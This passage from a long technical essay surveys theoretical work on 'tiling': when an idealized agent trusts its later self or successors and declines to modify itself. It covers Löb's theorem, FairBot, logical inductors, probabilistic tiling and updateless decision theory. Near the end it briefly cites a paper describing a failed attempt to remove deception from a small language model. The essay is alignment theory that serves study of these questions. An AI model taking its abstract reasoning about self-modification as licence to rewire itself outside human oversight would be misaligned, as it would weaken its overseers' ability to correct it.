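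In the two-button problem, "green, green" is the better plan, but each step of "red, red" looks sensible when the agent reaches it. An agent that checks only whether its trust is self-fulfilling can therefore settle for "red, red", so it also has to compare the plans before it starts.

Löb's theorem can produce self-fulfilling trust between separate agents as well as within one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. One program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. If PA proves that both cooperate, then each finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so the statement is true. PA can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate. The same reasoning leads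 agents to continue forever when they ask about continuing first.

This trust is safe, although it looks circular. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates because it has proved that the other will, so both proofs are borne out. For the button agents, by contrast, a proof that somebody will press leads them not to press.

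## How far a reasoner that learns about itself can meet the requirement

An agent can use a record of its past calculations to correct its trust in the next one. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe an algorithm that learns in this way about mathematical statements of every kind, including statements about its own probabilities. They call a system that meets their standard a logical inductor and prove that it comes to trust its later probabilities. It is harder to show that an agent built on a logical inductor comes to trust its later choices. The known proofs rely on assumptions that fail in some natural cases.

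### A market in mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who hasn't computed the digit would sensibly give 7 a probability of about 10%. An agent that hasn't yet multiplied the numbers beside the two boxes is in the same position.

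Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The inductor sets a price for every share each day, and that price is its probability for the statement on that day. A slow process also publishes theorems, for example every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n symbols on day n. The traders are efficient computer programs that read the prices and place orders. A program is efficient if the number of steps it takes on day n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n³.

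A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. A trader exploits a market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. For example, a trader could exploit a market that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents by buying one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 10, the trader would have risked $5 by then and would gain 50 cents a day afterward.

Garrabrant and colleagues show how to build one. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, caps their losses and merges them into a single large trader. On day n it finds prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The large trader's total gains never exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so neither it nor any of the traders merged into it can exploit the market.

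Such prices exist only because each trader's orders have to change gradually with the price. Otherwise, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, and it would profit at every price. If its orders have to change gradually from buying to selling, there is some price at which it does neither.

The inductor has to learn patterns because traders could otherwise exploit it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though PA can't prove this in general, and the outputs take longer and longer to compute. If the inductor often gave "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" a probability well below 1 on day n, a trader could buy shares in the statement at that price and profit when the computation ended. The inductor must therefore learn to give these statements probabilities close to 1, perhaps long before anyone can check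 them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the later ones.

A logical inductor can learn to trust PA in the same way. The agents that quit the game with Quit, Continue and Explode did so because PA can't prove its own consistency. If PA is consistent, an inductor based on it becomes almost certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even if that length grows as fast as 2^(2^n). But its probability that PA is consistent outright never approaches 0 or 1, because PA's theorems don't rule out nonstandard models in which an infinite number encodes a proof of a contradiction. An agent whose later self has limited time needs confidence only about proofs of limited length.

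### What the inductor expects to think later

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be statements that an efficient program can write down, one for each day. Let Pₙ be the inductor's probability on day n, let Eₙ be an average weighted by its probabilities that day, and let m be a later day that depends on n. The first theorem about self-trust is

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)),

where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's probability therefore comes to equal the average of the probabilities that the inductor thinks it may have later. The same holds for expected values, such as the expected payoff of a plan.

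To see why, suppose the inductor kept pricing statements at 50 cents while expecting to price them at 70 cents later. A trader could buy each share for 50 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a contract that pays out the later price. Later, the trader could sell the share at that price, use the proceeds to pay out the contract, and keep the 20-cent difference. This theorem is the averaged form of van Fraassen's Reflection, applied to a reasoner that revises its beliefs by calculating.

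The theorem isn't enough to justify waiting in the boxes problem. Suppose each day brings a new version of the problem, with a calculation too long for an efficient program to finish that day. Today the agent assigns box A a probability of 0.5. A later self that tossed a coin and became certain of one box would also assign box A a probability of 0.5 on average, but its opinion would be worthless. Today's agent needs reason to think that its later confidence will be correlated with the truth.

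Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem provides that reason. Roughly, for any level p, it shows that in the limit

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

Here φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. With p = 0.95, the inductor now gives box A a probability of at least about 0.95, conditional on later giving it a probability above 0.95. The same goes for box B. If the agent expects to become this confident about one of the boxes, waiting is worth at least about $95. It can therefore turn down the $70 without having to predict which box it will open, which satisfies the Vingean principle.

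The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "P_later(φ) > p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later probability is p or less, 1 if it exceeds p by more than a small margin, and somewhere in between otherwise. In these terms, the theorem is that, in the limit,

Eₙ(φ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w).

The threshold has to be soft because some sentences refer to the inductor's own later probabilities. Let φ be a sentence equivalent to "I will later give φ a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so conditional on that, the inductor should now give φ a probability of 0. A sharp threshold at 0.5 would require this conditional probability to be at least 0.5.

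As with the similar sentence in Christiano and colleagues' system, the inductor's probability for φ settles at the threshold. It ends up so close to 0.5 that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be above or below.

Whether φ is true depends on a sharp threshold at 0.5 in the inductor's later probability for φ, but the weight w hardly changes near that threshold. Conditional on the later probability being exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns φ a probability close to 0. Conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ about 0.5. The inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still expect to do better than that self on a sentence designed to mislead it.

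### Guarantees without a date

Both theorems hold only in the limit. They don't give a day by which today's probability will be within, say, one percentage point of the expected later one, and they guarantee nothing about any single statement.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every theorem, how long the inductor will take to learn it. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any target price below $1 and compute a day after which the price would stay above the target if the sentence was provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching the prices. If there is a proof, the search finds it. If there isn't, the price converges to a value below $1, so it will eventually be below some target after the day computed for that target, which shows that there is no proof. But no program can decide provability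 for every sentence, so no program can compute these days.

*Logical Induction* also shows that a logical inductor remains one if its probabilities are altered on finitely many days. It could therefore give absurd probabilities for its first million days and still satisfy every theorem about logical inductors. In the long run, the inductor's self-trust can be both high and accurate for suitable lists of statements. But an agent facing the boxes on day 40 can't tell from the theorems whether its self-trust is accurate yet.

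### From trusted probabilities to trusted choices

A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, so an agent that uses one also needs a rule for choosing. One tiling theorem is about an agent that takes either act 0 or act 1 at each step. A known, computable function U gives every infinite sequence of acts a value between 0 and 1. The agent takes the act with the higher expected value of U, given its past acts and the fact that it will make all its later choices itself. U must be continuous, which again rules out goals without a deadline.

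The theorem compares the agent's own choices with those of any efficiently computable rule B, such as "always take act 1" or "take act 1 on prime-numbered days". Under an assumption about how the agent values its own choices, it eventually values making the next c choices itself at least as highly as leaving them to B, where c is a number fixed in advance.

Continuity alone would make the theorem trivial, because late acts matter so little that any two rules for choosing them are almost equally good. The theorem therefore measures differences in value relative to an upper bound on how much the remaining acts can change the value. A mistake that loses half of the value still at stake counts equally on day 10 and day 1,000.

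The key assumption is that, in the limit, the agent gives "whatever I choose next" the same expected value as the particular act it chooses. This is close to Faith in Argmax, which Demski and colleagues also assume in their 2025 theorems. Here the assumption must hold even when the agent supposes that its most recent acts, up to a fixed number, were different. If three recent acts could have been different, there are 2³ = 8 recent histories to cover. An efficient program must also be able to bound how slowly the difference between the two expected values disappears.

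The proof begins with a single choice. Every comparison in it holds in the limit.

1. By assumption, "whatever I choose" is worth the same to the agent as the particular act it will choose.
2. The agent picks the act with the higher expected value, so that act is worth at least as much to it as B's act.
3. B's act is worth the same to the agent whether the agent describes it as "whatever B picks" or as, say, "act 1". This step needs B to be efficiently computable, so that the agent can work out which act B picks.

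So the agent values choosing for itself at least as highly as following B once. The proof then compares following B once with following B twice.

4. By the first self-trust theorem, today's value for "follow B once, then choose for myself" equals the value that today's agent expects to give it tomorrow.
5. After taking B's first act, tomorrow's agent values "whatever I choose" the same as the particular act it will choose. The agent may never follow B, so this step needs the assumption for a history that might not happen.
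6. That act is worth at least as much to tomorrow's agent as B's second act, because of how the agent chooses.
7. By the self-trust theorem again, today's agent also values following B once at least as highly as following B twice.

By the same argument, following B twice is at least as good as following it three times, and so on until the assumption no longer covers the recent history.

The agent today doesn't need to predict its own choice tomorrow, but it does have to work out B's. If B used the inductor's future prices, or simulated a complicated environment before each act, the agent couldn't work out B's acts in advance and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore shows that the agent prefers its own choices to those of simpler rules, but it doesn't cover successors at least as capable as the agent, which the Vingean principle was meant to include.

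Knowing U helps the agent because it can calculate afterward what a different act would have earned. It takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem and learns to cross in Troll Bridge. In Newcomb's problem it learns to take both boxes, because its calculation changes the act without changing the prediction.

### Where the proof breaks

Suppose the environment simulates the agent to predict its next act, then gives a reward of 0 for the predicted act and 1 for the other. As in matching pennies against a perfect predictor, the agent values each particular act at 1/2 but "whatever I choose" at 0. Step 1 of the proof requires these values to be equal, so the theorem doesn't apply.

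If the environment kept simulating the old program, the agent could gain by switching to the rule "always take act 0". It would then be rewarded whenever the old program would have taken act 1, about half the time. The agent's distrust of itself is accurate here because its own choices get no reward. If a theorem guaranteed that the agent had high self-trust in every environment, the agent would be wrong in this one.

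Forgetting causes a different problem. Suppose an agent remembers only its last five acts and assumes that it acted as usual before then. It considers following a rule for ten days that would have it leave the front door unlocked on the first day. On day eight, it would assume it had locked the door as usual and plan as if the house were secure. The agent knows today that this assumption would be false, so it can't rely on its day-eight judgement. With a limited memory, the proof works only for about as many steps as the agent remembers, however large c is.

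The agent can't avoid this by having the inductor consider every possible past. There are 2⁵⁰ possible histories of 50 acts, more than a quadrillion, and an inductor has no way to pick out the actual one. In the theorem, the traders therefore get a list of the acts the agent has taken. Without it, there might be no trader that could find the statements about the agent's real situation.

The proof also fails for plans that get longer over time. The number of equalities it needs grows with the length of the plan, and the later ones may take longer to become accurate. Suppose the proof needs one more equality each day, and the kth takes 2^k days to become nearly exact. On day 1,000 it needs 1,000 equalities, but only the first nine are nearly exact.

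A parable about a long-distance swimmer shows how this affects a decision. The swimmer wants to reach an island that keeps moving further away. She believes that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but she isn't completely sure at each stroke that she would go on to the next, so she stays ashore. In the following example, which isn't from the literature, there are two islands, and her doubt about each stroke on day t is 1/t. One island is always 100 strokes away, and the other is t strokes away on day t.

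| Day | Doubt about each stroke | Expected chance of finishing 100 strokes | Expected chance of finishing t strokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 99% | 37% |

If reaching an island is worth 1, staying ashore 0.5 and drowning 0, she will eventually set out for the fixed island but never for the moving one. Her trust that she will make each stroke approaches certainty, but this doesn't make her nearly certain of completing the whole swim to the moving island. If she would in fact always keep swimming, her trust in the whole swim is far too low. A theorem about a fixed number of steps doesn't correct that error, because the swim to the moving island keeps getting longer.

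### Acts that the agent never takes

An agent usually has no formula for what its other acts would have earned, so it has to learn from experience, and it sees the results of only the acts it takes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that a logical inductor can then lead an agent to take $5 instead of $10 forever.

The agent compares its expected payoffs conditional on taking $5 and conditional on taking $10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that taking $5 will pay $5 and that taking $10 will pay less. The second bet is conditional, so the trader gets its stake back if the agent doesn't take the $10. The bets make $5 look better, so the agent takes $5. The trader's first bet is accurate and its second is void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The inductor still meets its standard, because its mistake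 is about an act that never happens.

A commenter suggests preventing this by making the inductor give every act at least a small probability before each decision. Another replies that the trader still wouldn't lose anything, because the void bets lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10. Others point out that an inductor would avoid this problem if it respected simple logical relationships and gave probability 1 to everything already proved. The example represents harder cases, where the agent can't prove what its acts lead to and has to generalize from experience.

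If the agent takes each act at random with a small probability, it learns to take the $10 almost every time. But these experiments can mislead it about a predictor that can't foresee them, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma against an imitator. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* adds a much larger reward, which the agent gets if a predictor predicts that it will take the $5. The predictor uses the same inductor as the agent, so its prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes in an experiment. Taking the $10 always seems to pay $5 more, so the agent misses the large reward.

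The same post describes a case where an agent has reason to bind a later self that knows more than it does. The agent will learn whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 and then take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward if a powerful predictor that doesn't know the bit expects that the agent would have taken $5 had the bit been 0. Suppose the reward is $100 and both bit values are equally likely. An agent that takes $5 on a 0 and $10 on a 1 gets $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. But once the agent learns that the bit is 0, it can no longer get the reward, so it takes the $10. The predictor foresees this, so the agent also gets only $10 if the bit is 1. Before learning the bit, the agent would therefore want to commit to taking $5 on a 0, even though its later self will know more and have no false beliefs.

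An agent with ordinary probabilities could solve this by choosing a complete policy using the beliefs it held before learning the bit. A logical inductor has no equivalent starting point, because its later probabilities don't come simply from updating a fixed set of early beliefs. According to the post, nobody knew how to combine this kind of planning with uncertainty about mathematics.

The lack of evidence about untaken acts matters even more when an agent considers changing its own program. The agent can't observe how well it would have done after a change it never made, so its views on such changes are among its least tested beliefs.

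### Looking one step ahead

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, from 2018, tries to avoid some of these difficulties by looking only one step ahead. At each step, the agent chooses both an act and the program that will make the next choice. It aims to maximize expected utility on the condition that it takes the act. The post argues that such an agent will always choose a successor that also maximizes expected utility, under four assumptions:

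1. "Whatever I choose" has the same expected utility as the particular option the agent will choose.
2. The environment is fair, so an act followed by a given successor is worth the same whichever program takes the act.
3. The maximizer can work out what a rival program would do and copy it. In particular, it can take the rival's act and appoint the rival's successor.
4. Supposing that the later self will take act x, today's expected utility equals the later expected utility that today's agent expects on the same supposition.

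The hamster dance example shows why the third assumption is needed. An environment rewards the agent for doing this dance, which the agent is fairly sure it remembers. Another program always gets the steps right. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the next move is to raise its left arm, and a correct move is worth 1. Raising the left arm then has an expected value of 0.8, while the dance program's move, whatever it is, is worth 1. The agent would do better to hand control to the dance program, even though the environment is fair. If the agent can work out the program's next move, it can make that move itself and keep its own design.

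Suppose today's agent strictly prefers to hand over to a rival program that would take act x and then appoint successor C. By the third assumption, tomorrow's maximizer could also choose x and C, so it will choose an option that looks at least as good. By the first assumption, "whatever I choose" is then worth at least as much as x and C, and by the second, x and C are worth the same whoever chooses them. So tomorrow's maximizer would value its own choice at least as highly as the rival's. By the fourth assumption, today's agent must agree, which contradicts its strict preference for the rival. If the agent breaks ties in favour of its own design, it keeps that design at every step.

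This argument covers more capable rivals than the theorem about rule B does, because today's agent doesn't have to know what the rival will do, as long as tomorrow's maximizer can work it out in time. The agent can also follow a long plan by copying one move at a time, and can still change its mind. But one program still has to be able to work out the choices of all the others. A commenter on *Probabilistic Tiling* also notes that the agent searches only a limited set of programs, all of which might be far from optimal.

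The proof relies on two conflicting assumptions. The agent must give every act some probability, for example by occasionally acting at random, so that it has sensible expectations about each one. But it must also take the option that looks best at every step. Suppose the agent takes the $5 one time in a hundred to keep learning about it. It then earns $9.95 on average, while a successor that always took the $10 would earn $10. The agent therefore prefers a successor that doesn't experiment, but that successor would stop collecting the evidence that made the comparison reliable.

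The agent could experiment less over time. *Probabilistic Tiling* notes that the inductor's guarantees still apply if the probability of an act falls slowly enough that its sum over all days is infinite. A probability of 1/n on day n meets this condition, while 1/n² doesn't, because the agent would then expect to try the act fewer than two times in total. The agent loses less by experimenting less often, but on any given day it would still expect a successor that skipped the experiments to do slightly better.

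The main objection was to the fourth assumption, which the post acknowledges is false in general. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and nobody will see the result until next week. Supposing the coin lands heads, today's agent values the ticket at $1. But tomorrow's agent still won't know the result, so it will value the ticket at 50 cents even if the coin lands heads. The assumption becomes plausible if the later agent is certain to know whether the supposition is true.

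A commenter objects that logical inductors don't reach this certainty about every true statement. If a true statement can be neither proved nor refuted, its probability doesn't approach 1. The author replies that the argument needs the assumption only for statements such as "my later self takes act x", which a proof will settle. The commenter points out that the proof must then settle the statement by the day of the decision, not just eventually, and the author agrees.

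The commenter also asks whether a weaker rule, that today's conditional expectation equals the average of later conditional expectations, would be enough. The author explains that it wouldn't, because the supposition has to apply to today's view of the later expectation as a whole. The author later becomes less confident that the fourth assumption holds for all the suppositions it was meant to cover.

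Even if all four assumptions held in the limit, the proof would still need exact equalities. A logical inductor has small errors on every actual day, and *Probabilistic Tiling* doesn't show that they stay small over a long chain of successors. Looking one step ahead might keep these errors from building up as the swimmer's doubts do, but this hasn't been shown. The paper also leaves open what the agent would do with a button that it should press eventually, but only after waiting as long as it can.

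## Expected-utility agents that assume their later choices are good

An agent that learns from a logical inductor reaches accurate self-trust only in the long run, if at all. Demski and colleagues instead assume that an agent already expects its later choices to be good, and they prove that it then doesn't prefer to change itself, though they offer their theorems as mathematical sketches. Their agents maximize expected utility and don't need a proof that an act is good before taking it. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, his call for help with the tiling problem, Demski explains that he lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

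### Acting as one would have committed to act

The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the act it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The agent knows all of this in advance. An agent willing to pay gains (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on what it sees will refuse. Before the flip, that same agent would pay up to $45 for a device that forced it to hand over the $10, so it doesn't trust its later self.

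A UDT agent pays the $10 and does not need the device. It still evaluates its acts by its prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. It uses its observations only to identify which choice it is making.

The newer version of the theory, UDT 1.1, picks a complete policy at once, with a response for each observation the agent might make:

choose the policy π with the highest E(utility | my policy is π).

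The older version, UDT 1.0, picks one response at a time. On observing o, it applies this rule:

choose the act a with the highest E(utility | I respond to o with a).

Both expectations use the prior. UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, so it needs beliefs about what its other responses will be.

### The red and green buttons

Dai found that UDT 1.0 can fail when its choices must be coordinated. In the two-button problem, an agent presses a green or red button twice and receives $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixed pair. The agent knows which press it is making, so the two presses are responses to different observations, and UDT 1.0 chooses them separately.

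Let p be the probability that the other press is green, and suppose that choosing a colour now doesn't change p. Green is worth 10p dollars and red is worth 5(1 − p), so the agent presses green only if

10p > 5(1 − p), that is, p > 1/3.

With p at 0.4, green is worth $4 and red $3, so the agent presses green twice and collects $10. With p below one third, it presses red twice, so its doubt that the other press will be green proves correct. If it later saw a record of both presses, it would have even less reason to expect green next time.

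The two probabilities can also differ. Suppose the agent thinks its second press has a 40% chance of being green and its first press a 30% chance. It then presses green first and red second, and gets nothing.

The one-third threshold disappears if the agent treats each press as evidence about the other. If it thinks the presses have an 80% chance of matching, whichever colour it chooses, green is worth $8 and red $4. If the agent didn't know which press it was making, both presses would be the same response to the same observation, so they would be certain to match and UDT 1.0 would press green every time.

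### Two theorems that prove too little

To state the theorems, Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying act with one that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, it can also go through the same motions without rewiring anything. If the rewiring would make it turn left tomorrow, a policy of soldering today has the same outward effect as a policy of pretending to solder today and choosing to turn left tomorrow. They call the second policy the effective policy of the first.

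Theorem 1 covers agents that choose a complete policy at the outset, as UDT 1.1 does. It assumes fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Even if the agent repeats the calculation at each step, it has no later decision to trust.

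Theorem 2 is about UDT 1.0. It keeps the fairness assumption and adds Policy Coordination. Under this added assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent must also rate each individual response in that policy at least as highly as its actual response. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying act m to every ordinary act at some observation. It then takes m.
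2. By fairness, the effective policy is worth as much as the agent's actual policy.
3. By Policy Coordination, the agent rates the effective policy's response at this observation at least as highly as m.
4. That response is an ordinary act, which contradicts step 1.

An agent that presses red twice breaks the second assumption, Policy Coordination, because it rates each green press below a red one even though "green, green" is the better policy. The assumption rules out exactly such cases, in which UDT 1.0 has a reason to change itself. Demski and colleagues call it bold and unjustifiable.

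### The third theorem, line by line

Theorem 3 makes UDT 1.0 reason about its own decision rule. It needs five assumptions.

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying act fixes exactly one other response, and the response it fixes isn't itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying act is worth as much as its lookalike would be if the agent were going to give the fixed response anyway.
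- Faith in Joint Argmax: take the pair of responses that the agent rates highest, and describe the second one only as "the second half of my highest-rated pair". With the best first response, this description must be worth at least as much to the agent as the pair itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the second response it rates highest on its own is also the second half of its highest-rated pair.
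- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that each response it gives will be the one its rule rates highest. It needn't know which response that is.

The boxes problem can illustrate this, though the paper doesn't use it. The result of tomorrow's calculation, "even" or "odd", counts as something the later self observes, and we assume it is right 95% of the time. Tonight the agent can take $70, wait, or wait after fitting a wire that makes it open box A if the result is odd. It already expects to open A if the result is even. V(a) is the value of act a tonight, and V(a, b) is its value if the response to "odd" is b. In lines 2 to 6, "best" means the best of tonight's ordinary acts, including the lookalike.

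1. V(wire) = V(pretend to fit the wire, open A), by Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness. The agent would open A whatever the result, so the value is $50.
2. This is at most the best V(a, open A), because pretending is one of the ordinary acts. Taking the money makes the response to "odd" irrelevant, so the value is $70.
3. This is at most the best V(a, b) over all responses b, because "open A" is one of them. Waiting and then opening B is worth $95.
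4. This is at most the best value of a followed by "the second half of my highest-rated pair". Faith in Joint Argmax is exactly this inequality. The value is $95.
5. This equals the best value of a followed by "the response I rate highest on its own", by Action Coordination. The value is still $95.
6. This equals the best V(a). By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will give the response it rates highest, and supposing something already certain changes nothing. Waiting is worth $95.

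So V(wire), which is $50 here, is no higher than the value of the best ordinary act, which is $95. The same argument applies to any self-modifying act that meets the assumptions, so the agent never strictly prefers such an act to the best ordinary one.

From line 4 onwards, the agent refers to its later response only by description, as the Vingean principle requires. This is why Demski and colleagues prefer the third theorem to the other two. In that theorem, the agent declines to modify itself because of what it believes about its own rule.

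The example of the red and green buttons shows how strong the assumptions still are. Suppose the agent is certain that its second press will be red, and it can wire that press to green. Lines 1 to 4 all equal $10. Line 5 equals only $5, because the best second press on its own is red, while the best pair is "green, green". Action Coordination fails, and the agent wants to wire the second press to green. If the agent is instead certain that its second press will be green, every line equals $10 and the wiring gains nothing.

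An agent that gives its second press a 40% chance of being green lies between these cases. It presses green first, but it values that press at $4 and would value it at $10 with the wire. It trusts itself enough to make the right first press, but not enough to stop wanting to modify itself. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, since the assumptions together would make it certain that its second press will be green.

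Demski and colleagues' appendix contains an earlier version of the theorem with a simpler coordination assumption, under which learning one response never changes which other response is best. That version excludes the two-button problem, because even an agent certain it will press green should press red when supposing that its other press is red. The main version covers the problem if the agent has the right expectations.

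### Faith that can be too high

Faith in Joint Argmax sets a lower limit on the value the agent assigns to its later choice. It sets no upper limit, and the proof doesn't need one. Every value in the proof's six lines is the agent's own expectation, so the proof doesn't depend on how well the agent will actually choose.

A careless calculator might be right 60% of the time but believe it is right 95% of the time. Its expectations exactly match the careful calculator's. It satisfies all five assumptions, does not want to fit the wire, turns down the $70, and wins $60 on average.

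The agents that consult a reflective oracle and never press their button are a more extreme case. Each values waiting at 1, the highest possible value, whether or not it first wires the next agent to press. No agent therefore has a strict reason to do the wiring, and their designs persist forever.

Theorem 3 therefore guarantees that the agent has no wish to self-modify, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent's self-trust is accurate, and the requirement is that self-trust be both high and not wrong. Demski and colleagues observe that the agent must know the exact value of its future choice "or, perhaps, overestimate that value", but they raise this to show how demanding the assumption is. They object that an agent that can't foresee its choice must still value it at least as highly as if it could, which they consider almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

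We could add the missing half as an assumption. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, calls a decision problem calibrated for an agent when the agent's expectations match what objectively happens. He argues that it is unfair to judge a decision rule by how it performs with false beliefs. If we require calibration, the careless calculator has to value waiting at $60, so it takes the $70. But its accuracy then comes from how we set up the problem, much as the trust in Theorem 2 came from Policy Coordination.

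Demski concedes that calibration isn't always realistic, since agents can be deeply mistaken about their circumstances and Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee that they become calibrated. He would replace it only with more realistic guarantees about learning. An agent may be unable to observe its own beliefs or decision rule directly, but it should learn over time how it behaves.

### Limits on the modifications

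The theorem also covers only modifications that fix a single response that the later self could have chosen freely. It applies to wiring a hand to open box A, but not to an implant that improves tomorrow's arithmetic or to a modification that checks the current policy and then changes it accordingly.

Demski and colleagues call these restrictions severe but expect that they can be relaxed a good deal. They suspect that some limit will remain for agents that learn. If a modification changes an agent permanently, its consequences never end, so the agent can't find out from experience how good the modification was.

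In the 2025 paper, modifications are also certain to work. Demski changed this in a follow-up, *Communication & Trust*. According to his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the follow-up gives every act some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, with no special class of self-modifying acts. He regards this as an incremental improvement. This is the more natural model, because ordinary acts such as crossing a busy road or skipping a night's sleep also put an agent's later reasoning at risk.

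Another difficulty is that the proof's notation puts "the response I rate highest", a statement about the agent's own expectations, inside another expectation. The agent's probabilities therefore have to describe themselves, which led to contradictions until Christiano and colleagues loosened the requirement. Demski and colleagues suggest rebuilding their theorem in that framework, but no practical program could compute the probabilities that framework uses.

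The proof also needs values for pairs of responses that the agent may be certain it won't give. An agent that is certain it will press green twice must still assign a value to "red, red", even though the usual formula again gives 0/0.

### What a reasoner with limited computation would need

Demski and colleagues want to replace the idealized prior with a logical inductor. But UDT keeps acting on its earliest beliefs, and an inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. *Coherent Care* treats the need to supply a prior as a drawback of UDT, and asks which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. Agents that update don't face this question, because their decisions depend only on their current beliefs.

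A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests a way around this. The coin's probability of heads, h, is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before the flip that counts, Omega shows the agent some practice flips. On tails, Omega pays the $100 if the agent would have paid $10 on heads after seeing the same practice flips. For a given h, being willing to pay has an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h is below 10/11 (about 0.909).

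After eight practice flips that all land heads, the probability of another head is 9/10, and the agent should be willing to pay. After ten heads in a row, the probability is 11/12, and it should refuse. A UDT agent does both, so it behaves as if it had updated on the practice flips.

In a second version, Omega ignores which practice flips came up. On tails, it pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, summed over everything the agent might have seen. The UDT agent then pays even after ten heads, because each situation in which it would pay raises its chance of getting the $100. So UDT acts on its evidence unless somebody else's behaviour depends on what it would have done with different evidence. Demski and colleagues want agents to treat calculations the same way. They think an agent should use the result of tomorrow's multiplication unless, for example,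 a predictor will reward it for how it would have acted on a different result.

Stating this as a rule requires saying what an agent observes when it thinks. Thinking changes its probabilities without giving it new facts from outside. Demski and colleagues propose treating the full list of its current probabilities as the observation. But on any day, an inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a sentence that lists all of tomorrow's probabilities is longer than any of them, so the inductor has not yet assigned it a probability.

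Sam Eisenstat's unpublished solution, Bayesian Logical Induction, adds rules for these long sentences. For any possible price list Q, today's probability for a statement, given that tomorrow's list is Q, must equal the statement's price in Q. This rule builds in van Fraassen's Reflection by definition and makes each day's change of prices an ordinary update on evidence.

The rules alone aren't enough, because an inductor can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. In the boxes problem, it would be certain that tomorrow's probability for box A will still be one half. An agent that relied on that belief would value waiting at only $50 and take the $70, however good it was at multiplication. It would obey Reflection but have far too little trust in its later thinking.

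Demski and colleagues therefore suggest two more conditions. The expected value of the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of their expected values. And an agent that believes a general claim should believe each instance of it at least as strongly, so that what it has learned about short sentences carries over to long ones. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would allow a more realistic tiling theorem for UDT 1.0. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier tried to define UDT for logical inductors, but they didn't think the resulting version was very good, and they didn't get such a theorem from it.

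### A gap that shrinks on average

A later text, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to supply such a theorem. It is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025. The author is probably Eduard Kapelko. The text appears on the personal website of a doctoral student in mathematics, who introduces himself as Ed in *Welcome to my digital garden!* and lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects. That paper matches Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), which describes a failed attempt to remove deception from a small language model. He published the text himself, and no public review of its proofs appears to exist, so its theorems are best read as unverified claims.

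Suppose the agent undervalues "the second half of my highest-rated pair" by at most ε. The proof of Theorem 3 uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, at line 4, so the error carries through unchanged, and the agent prefers a self-modifying act to the best ordinary act by at most ε. For example, if it undervalues its later choice by $2, a modification can look at most $2 better than the best ordinary act.

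In the text, the agent repeatedly faces the same pair of choices and sees what it earns, so that its error can shrink. According to the text's argument, the average error over all rounds goes to zero if the agent's probabilities for the events it uses to compare acts match how often those events happen, and if its rewards reveal the true value of each pair of responses in the long run.

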